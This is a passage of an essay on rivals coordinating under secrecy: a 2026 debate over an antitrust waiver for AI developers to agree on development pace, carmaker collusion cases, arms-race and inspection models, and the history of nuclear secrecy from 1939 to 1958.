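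### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that safety research was not keeping up. He proposed three steps:

- **Independent evaluators** would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would check its safety practices and report incidents as they happened.
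- **Developers in democratic countries** would agree on common standards and limits. A model that reached a certain level of skill at hacking, for example, would have to pass set safety tests before its developer went any further. They might also limit computing power, or the use of AI to improve AI.
- **Governments around the world**, including undemocratic ones, would join an agreement with inspections.

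Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same that day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces. A company can admit evaluators without making any agreement with its competitors, so this step raises few antitrust problems. The common limits do raise such problems, and Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

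Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, responded that a request for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging". According to The Indian Express, he explained that such companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. He did not name Anthropic and stressed that he was giving a personal opinion.

Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and he offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was also reportedly considering new guidance. Two former officials agreed that no exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, said existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden, said the antitrust laws do not prohibit genuine work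 on safety and security.

OpenAI did not ask for a waiver either. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the big American laboratories of forming a cartel in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it evidently did not object to every joint commitment.

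Some of these people were answering different questions. Lehane was talking about safety work in general and Kanter about legitimate collaboration, while Amodei wanted permission for conversations that could lead to common limits. One can consistently think that developers need no waiver to exchange warnings but would need one to agree on a pace of development.

A lawsuit soon showed why reassurance from officials may not be enough. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI). They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, reducing the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

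The plaintiffs rely heavily on the public replies to Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. To win, they must show that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders held similar opinions. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, before the essay appeared and for its own reasons. The plaintiffs may also have to show that better models would otherwise have reached them. Legal 500's November update describes a recent case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims against Google because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have existed without Google's conduct. The update mentions no ruling in the AI case.

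Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, and the agencies cannot prevent one. Their guidance describes what they will prosecute, and courts may find it persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The risk of such lawsuits is probably the best argument for changing the law.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed an antitrust exemption in a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version of that bill failed 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk. On 1 December, Lau,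 Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that members of Congress were still trying to add other provisions to the final bill. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

As reported, the Banks–Schiff exemption covers information sharing but not agreements on speed, so it would not give Amodei the common limits he wants. It would mostly protect exchanges that officials already consider lawful, but it could still help by stopping private lawsuits over warnings and removing the companies' stated reason for holding back at the Forum.

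A broader exemption has little support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request a ruse. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One preferred regulation in advance. If the government required every developer to slow down, the companies would not need an agreement that could violate the Sherman Act.

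### Carmakers that held back safeguards

Critics of an exemption have good reason to worry about collusion. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that reduces smog.

The companies had presented their cooperation as a public service, since they shared patents on such equipment free of charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed to introduce the equipment only on dates they all accepted. In 1964, according to the complaint, they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers fitted their own controls to the 1966 models. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting guilt, and the settlement banned agreements to hold back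 the technology.

The same incentive can arise with batteries. Suppose a fire suppressor costs Kestrel 40 but wins it 60 of Marlow's profit if Marlow doesn't fit one, and the same is true for Marlow. If only Kestrel fits the suppressor, Kestrel gains 20 and Marlow loses 60. If both fit it, no customers move and each loses 40. Each laboratory does better by fitting it whatever the other does, so buyers get safe batteries. But both laboratories would prefer to agree that neither will fit it. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the public is better off if the laboratories can't make that agreement.

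European carmakers repeated the pattern more recently. In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had colluded over systems that clean nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies met regularly and agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how much liquid the cars would use. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets.

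The Commission objected to only part of the companies' cooperation. It accepted a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, discussions of the liquid's quality and joint work on the software that controls the dose. This cooperation helped every company's system work without determining how clean its cars would be.

In both cases the carmakers held back a safeguard. A pacing agreement would hold back a dangerous technology, so the car cases do not show that such an agreement would harm the public. But developers that meet to discuss pace could also agree on how much testing is enough, and a minimum standard can easily become the most that anybody does. To guard against this, independent experts could check the developers' claims about what is technically possible, as the California episode suggests. The agreement could also leave every developer free to test for longer or add stronger safeguards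 than it requires.

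## Why states conceal their military technology

Courts can hold a company liable for breaking a contract with a rival, but no court can reliably make a state keep a promise about weapons. Each state therefore looks after its own safety, and in doing so often frightens the others.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before 1914, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to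 Berlin. Germany did build its fleet with Britain in mind, but the British navy could already threaten German trade and colonies.

The security dilemma can arise even in a stag hunt, where both sides would most like to disarm together. Jervis thought its main cause was the fear of being disarmed while the rival is armed. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain took a relaxed view of small conflicts in Europe because the sea protected it. Austria, which had strong powers on several sides, tried to control its neighbours' politics before they could threaten it.

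Governments make the security dilemma worse when they fail to notice it. A British army memo of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Persian-Afghan border, but omitted the possibility that neither would. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was proof that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. But governments can also be too ready to see fear in a rival, as British leaders were in the 1930s when they treated Hitler's Germany as an insecure country with limited grievances.

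According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. These two conditions give four possible situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Most dangerous | States alarm each other, but modest forces can keep them all safe |
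| **They look different** | States can arm without causing alarm, but aggressors do well | Safest |

A state can tell whether a rival's forces are offensive or defensive only if it can see them, so secrecy makes the two harder to distinguish.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist, described arms races with a pair of equations, which he set out most fully in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). If *x* and *y* are the arms of two similar states, they change at the rates

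d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*.

Here *k* is reaction, or how strongly each state responds to the other's arms; *a* is cost, or how much a state's existing arms discourage it from adding more; and *g* is grievance, which makes a state arm even against an unarmed rival.

Suppose that grievance is 10, cost is 1, and both states start with no arms. They then always have equal amounts, and each adds arms at a rate of 10 − (1 − *k*)*x* a year. If *k* is below 1, the race stops when this rate reaches zero, at

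*x* = 10/(1 − *k*).

| Reaction *k* | Each side's arms after 20 years | Where the race settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | Never |
| 1.1 | 639 | Never |

A small change in the reaction, *k*, has a large effect when *k* is close to 1. If each side overestimates the other's arms by 20%, the effect is the same as multiplying *k* by 1.2. A race with a *k* of 0.5 then settles at 25 instead of 20, but a race with a *k* of 0.9, which would have settled at 100, never settles because *k* rises to 1.08.

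Richardson tested the equations on military spending from 1909 to 1913, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The equations fit closely, but five years of spending give only four annual increases, so the fit was weak evidence.

In Richardson's equations, neither state plans ahead, bargains or tries to deceive the other. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They assume that each state knows what arms the other has, so they can't explain why a state would hide its own. They also add up all arms into a single quantity, so they suit a quantitative arms race better than a race for a new technology.

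In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model an arms race as a strategic choice by two states. Each state almost certainly prefers that neither acquires new weapons, but there is a small chance that it would acquire them whatever the other did. Neither knows which kind of rival it faces. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which this uncertainty always leads to an arms race.

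Fear can lead every government to arm, even if 95% of them would have preferred that nobody did. Suppose that 5% of possible governments always arm. Another 5% arm if they see at least a 5% chance that the rival will, another 5% if they see at least a 10% chance, and so on. The first group gives the second a reason to arm, the second gives the third a reason, and eventually every government arms.

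If a state is unlikely enough to face a rival that will arm whatever happens, talking beforehand can bring the probability of a race close to zero. Talking is more useful here than it was for the battery laboratories, where a promise proved little. But this outcome is only one possible equilibrium. In another, the states ignore each other's messages and race as they would have without talking.

### Why a state hides its strength or its weakness

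A state could end much of its rivals' uncertainty about its military technology by showing them what it has. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and convincing ways to do so. States that conceal their technology therefore usually do so by choice.

States conceal weapons partly because a rival that knows about a weapon can prepare for it. In late 1950, China secretly moved some 300,000 soldiers into Korea, and American intelligence put the number at well under 100,000. Open deployment might have persuaded the American-led forces to halt, but it would also have let them prepare. Branislav Slantchev uses this case in *Feigning Weakness* (2010) to show why a strong state may pretend to be weak, even if doing so leads to war. Green and Long describe a similar choice in peacetime in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A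 secret weapon can influence a rival only if the rival learns of it, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. States are more willing to reveal a capability when it is not unique and when the rival may be unable to counter it.

**Bargaining.** States also gain from being unpredictable. Suppose a state always built exactly 50 missiles, and its rival, who could not see them, always offered just enough to avoid war with a state that had 50. The state could then save money by building none and still receive the same offer. The rival would come to expect this and offer less, which would give the state a reason to build missiles again. No fixed number can last, so each side has to guess what the other will do, and a wrong guess can lead to war. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that even states that begin with no secrets have reason to create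 them. They think this explains why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

**Preventive attack.** A state building a powerful weapon may hide it to avoid being attacked before the weapon is ready. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a state with two enemies, one of which would attack if the state were weak and the other if it were growing strong. Revealing how strong it is would provoke one of them, so the state may do best to keep this secret.

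**Ambiguity in place of weapons.** One argument for secrecy is that it can reduce the number of weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small state that may have acquired advanced weapons. The big power may be a hawk, which always attacks; a dove, which never does; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small state is probably unarmed.

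Suppose there is a 10% chance that the small state's rival is a hawk, a 40% chance that it is an opportunist and a 50% chance that it is a dove. The small state loses 100 if it is attacked while unarmed and 80 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons programme costs 2 and succeeds half the time.

- **If inspectors always reveal the truth**, an unarmed state faces a 50% chance of attack, for an expected loss of 50. An armed one faces only a 10% chance, for an expected loss of 8. Success is therefore worth 42, and a programme with an even chance of success is worth 21. The state always pays the 2.
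- **If nobody can see**, the chance of attack is the same whether or not the state is armed. Weapons only reduce the damage, by 20, so the programme pays for itself only if the chance of attack is above 20%. In equilibrium the chance is exactly 20%, and the small state builds only some of the time.

In this example, ambiguity reduces both the number of weapons and the overall chance of attack, which would be 30% with inspections. The drawback is that opportunists sometimes attack a state that turns out to be armed. If the programme cost 4 instead of 2, the chance of attack under ambiguity would be 40%, and the small state would be better off with inspections. An armed state still might not dare reveal its weapons, because the big power might conclude that it was the sort of state that would pass them to terrorists.

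The result depends on the assumption that the big power cannot credibly promise to spare an unarmed state. If it could, inspections would be safer for everyone. The model also assumes that inspection would lead the small state to arm. If weapons cost so much that the state would not build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Saddam Hussein, who refused to remove all doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. Other scholars attribute his behaviour to the danger that inspections posed to his life, and dispute the common view that he was bluffing to deter Iran.

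### The missile gap

Khrushchev created similar ambiguity by boasting about Soviet missile factories. American intelligence agencies could not observe most of the Soviet Union, so they based their forecasts largely on what its industry might be able to build.

| Date of estimate | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by the early 1960s |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961 |
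| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

The Soviet Union actually had about four intercontinental missiles deployed in 1961. American U-2 spy planes had found little sign of deployed missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights over the country ended after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a Corona spy satellite for the first time. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and after later missions American analysts lowered their estimate of deployed missiles to almost none.

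American secrecy helped to sustain the mistaken belief in a "missile gap", that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

Khrushchev's bluff did not serve him well either. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was far ahead. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, probably in part to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

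Ignorance explains only part of the American build-up that followed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles. The Kennedy administration settled on a force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it had learned that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles. Better intelligence quickly corrected the American forecasts, but by then the air force, Congress and the manufacturers had their own reasons to continue the build-up.

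### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should gain by agreeing to limits and letting each other check, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse full inspections because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but they find this incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

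In one model, a state could arm and a rival wants to stop it. Under a deal, the first state stays unarmed and the rival rewards it with better terms. The deal has to satisfy both states.

**The inspecting state needs enough transparency.** Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, *k* its cost, and *G* the gain from success. Let *S* be the reward that the cheat would lose when the other side found out, and τ the chance that monitoring detects a programme before it succeeds. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

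(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

If λ is 10%, *k* is 1, *G* is 200 and *S* is 50, the right-hand side is 19 and the left-hand side is 5 + 45τ. Monitoring must therefore detect at least 31% of secret programmes.

**The inspected state needs enough security.** With better monitoring, the inspecting state also learns more about its rival's weaknesses. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 60 to the inspecting state. Attacking is worth 40 without inspections, plus half a point for each percentage point in the chance of detecting a violation. At a 40% chance of detection, attacking is also worth 60, so the inspected state can't safely allow more monitoring than that.

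A deal is possible only if the detection needed is no more than the detection the inspected state can afford.

| Situation | Detection needed | Most that is safe | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 31% | 40% | Yes |
| Secret programmes succeed twice as often | 73% | 40% | No |
| Inspections reveal twice as much about weaknesses | 31% | 20% | No |
| Satellites alone detect 35% | 31% | No inspection needed | Yes |

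If inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two states could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

Limits on a weapon take more monitoring to verify when the weapon is small, quick to build or easy to mistake for something civilian. Inspections also expose more when the weapon shares a site with other secrets, or when the government hides most of what it does. For example, factories that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large and few, and civilians often run them. Turning that material into a bomb is a smaller job that a state could do at any of its military bases, so verifying a ban on it would require inspections that put far more military secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe (2023),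 in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states are also reluctant to limit a technology with valuable civilian uses.

### Iraq, warships and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, one of which is the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The most serious disputes concerned Saddam's palaces and the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. Saddam had reason to fear that inspections would endanger him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons.

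This explains the obstruction well. Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the trade-off, full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, which is harder to accept. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered one of Saddam's palaces the following month, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. It may have wanted a change of government whatever the inspectors found.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could detect any serious cheating. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found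 out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The United States likewise feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is probably their comparison of ships with aircraft, because the same governments were negotiating over both in the same years. The two kinds of weapon differed in other ways too, but officials' own papers show that they worried about inspection.

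The CIA observed in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. A 1964 American proposal to freeze missile forces failed, while the 1972 SALT I agreements, which had similar aims, succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites.

These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The figure shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

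Other writers emphasise different obstacles. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that no recent crisis has frightened governments as the Cold War's crises did, and that states are tempted to demand concessions on other matters in return for an agreement. Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics, especially hawks who trust no agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks are hard to satisfy because the other side won't allow inspections thorough enough to reassure them. These explanations can all be partly true. A crisis may frighten governments into negotiating, but they will still need an inspection scheme that endangers neither side. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, found that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, so good relations are evidently not essential.

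### Making inspection safer

Satellites help because they make weapons easier to detect without requiring the other side to let inspectors into its facilities. But they work best on large objects that stay in one place. The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were small and could be moved at night, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed inspectors as well.

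At first the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. The treaty relied instead on managed access, in which inspectors see enough to answer the question at issue and the host hides the rest. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the monitoring good enough.

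Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would not weaken the country. Governments may therefore overestimate how much inspections would harm them, because the officials who advise them have their own secrets to protect.

A neutral inspector that reported only whether a state was complying could, in principle, remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. The CIA used even United Nations inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence.

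States can also reassure each other with costly signals, which are actions that a state with aggressive plans would be unwilling to take. Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A signal is not reassuring just because it is expensive. In the stag hunt described earlier, a player that will hold back gains 2 by persuading its rival to hold back too (4 instead of 2). In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that intends to race gains 3 by persuading its rival to hold back (5 instead of 2). If sending a signal reduced every state's payoff by 2.5, only the aggressive state would send it.

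A useful signal must therefore harm an aggressive state more than a defensive one. Suppose that a defensive state loses 1 by giving up tanks, while an aggressive state loses 4 because it needs them for an invasion. If the signal works, the defensive state ends up with 3, more than the 2 it gets from mutual racing. The aggressive state would end up with only 1, so it keeps its tanks. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. Kydd treats concessions like these as signals that helped to end the Cold War.

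Such cuts can also make inspection easier. If an inspected state gives up the forces it would need to exploit a secret weapon, it gains less from cheating. In the example above, halving that gain from 200 to 100 lowers the required chance of detection from 31% to 9%. If the inspecting state gives up forces it could use to attack, it has less use for anything its inspectors learn, so the inspected state can safely show them more.

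A signal reveals only what the present government wants, and a later government may want something else. Sending the signal may also leave a state exposed if its rival is aggressive. Gorbachev could take that risk because he still had thousands of nuclear weapons. For states with less protection, Jervis recommended dividing one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. States can do this with tanks and missiles, which they can scrap in batches. Dividing up technical knowledge is harder, because a state that has handed over a design can't take it back.

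## Nuclear weapons from voluntary secrecy to inspection

Nobody can take back a published discovery, so in 1939 a few physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission out of the journals, before any government had asked them to. Governments soon took control of this information, and after 1945 they spent decades working out how much of it they could safely reveal to allies and enemies.

### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

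In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons, particles from the nucleus of an atom, could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, these might split more atoms in a chain reaction, which could provide the energy for a power station or a bomb.

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) uses letters and cables to reconstruct how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to keep such results from Germany. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. His colleagues disliked secrecy on principle and thought his chain reaction would never work.

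On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that he might soon cable to suggest a halt to publication. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working at Columbia University, had just found the same thing. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he agreed to let the journal delay their papers.

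The number of neutrons released when an atom splits (about 2.5) was still unpublished. It was important because a chain reaction keeps going only if at least one neutron from each split atom splits another. On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that they could do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

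Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team thought, correctly, that a bomb made from tons of ordinary uranium was a distant prospect. They wanted to develop nuclear power and might lose funding if somebody else published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep quiet. As far as they knew, the pact was the idea of two refugees without much standing, and they expected the manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union. They had also seen an American press release that wrongly implied that a Washington group had already published the main result. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the refusal to a letter in an American journal. Weart's version is more convincing because it rests on the cables, but in both versions Joliot thought that American physicists were already publishing.

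The French had a point about the number of laboratories. If each of six groups had been 90% likely to keep quiet, independently of the others, the chance of all six doing so would have been only 53%. Szilard replied that the Americans could hold out alone until Joliot gave in, since they would see his results and he would not see theirs. Szilard's colleagues at Columbia decided that secrecy was hopeless and published.

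On 22 April the French team published its estimate that each split atom released three to four neutrons. This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes.

### What the silence hid and revealed

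After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists kept publishing, and their government left any censorship to the physicists. Szilard held back one of his own papers, which showed that a nuclear reactor would probably work. In May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper too. Without realising it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb, which uses the element later named plutonium.

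Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organised voluntary secrecy across the country. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who would pass the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Authors would get credit later, when the papers appeared with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. Szilard had offered much the same terms in 1939, but by now the German army was overrunning France, and the request came from a committee of the National Research Council.

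Fermi's measurements of graphite were among the results that stayed secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap, but it would be useless if it absorbed too many neutrons. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that it absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, also asked. German physicists later measured graphite and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and never had enough.

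Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other historians think the secret mattered less. One German physicist worked out that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army apparently judged that very pure graphite would cost more than heavy water from occupied Norway. A published American figure might have changed that judgement. But even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been far from a bomb, because it never put anything like American resources into the project.

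A sudden stop in publication can also reveal secret work. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to a discovery about uranium that he had published in an American journal in 1940. He found none. The leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to say so. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that September. Flerov's letter may have contributed, but Soviet spies in Britain had been sending much better evidence since 1941.

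The censors kept technical knowledge secret but revealed capability information. They might have hidden both by continuing to publish harmless papers under the same famous names, but this would have taken more planning than a volunteer committee could manage.

The American government made a similar mistake with Smyth's history, which it published in August 1945 to show what the public could safely know. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors that made plutonium, and the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the deletion.

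### A race against a rival that had dropped out

The United States and Britain began work on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale. The Allies did not know this, so they guessed at German progress and preferred to err on the high side.

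By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large nuclear programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on this conclusion because the Germans might have hidden their work. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its chief scientist that there was no German bomb. The team seized the Germans' experimental reactor the following April and found that it had never sustained a chain reaction. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July.

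The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Hardly anyone followed him. He later recalled that some of his colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would end the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. American officials had discussed using the bomb against Japan as early as May 1943. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who oversaw war production, warned President Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and that Congress would investigate it harshly if it failed.

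In the simplest race models, only rivalry creates haste, but the Manhattan Project had other reasons to hurry by the time its rival disappeared. Capability information might have mattered more in 1942, before the project had spent much. If the American government had known about the German army's decision, it could have spent the money on other weapons. But it was also at war with Japan, so it might have built the bomb anyway.

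The project's secrecy sometimes kept safety information from its own workers. Enriched uranium can start a chain reaction by accident if too much of it collects in one place, especially in water. Richard Feynman, a physicist at the project's laboratory in Los Alamos, recalled that the army had not explained this to the staff of its uranium plant in Tennessee, because they were not supposed to know how a bomb worked. A visiting physicist found them storing the material unsafely. The laboratory then insisted on explaining the danger to them, and the plant changed its procedures.

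### How Britain came to build its own bomb

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in atomic bomb research, and the British government responded coolly when Roosevelt suggested a joint project. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them and no longer needed much help, so they cut back what they shared. Winston Churchill had to negotiate to get British scientists readmitted. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two governments promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or pass on information about it only with each other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war. In 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat.

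Congress ended the collaboration in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which banned the sharing of most information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country. A Soviet spy ring in Canada had come to light that February, which made Congress less willing to share. The wartime agreements had also been so secret that most members of Congress did not know about them. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, told Churchill years later that if he had seen the Quebec Agreement, the act would have been different.

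A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without American help. About two dozen scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain knew a good deal about bomb design but much less about how the Americans made plutonium. It built its own reactors and separation plant, and tested a bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test. The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1949, helped by information from Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission. The act therefore delayed an American ally, although the Soviet Union already had many of the secrets.

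Britain also had to learn about some hazards for itself. Neutrons store energy in a reactor's graphite, and the reactor can overheat if the graphite releases that energy suddenly. Such a release surprised the operators of Britain's plutonium reactors at Windscale in 1952. They began heating the graphite periodically to release the energy gradually. During one of these operations, in October 1957, a reactor caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the countryside. American advice on the original design might have helped, though the British operators had known about the problem for five years when the fire broke out. The two countries resumed full exchanges on nuclear weapons in 1958.

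### Plans to give up the bomb

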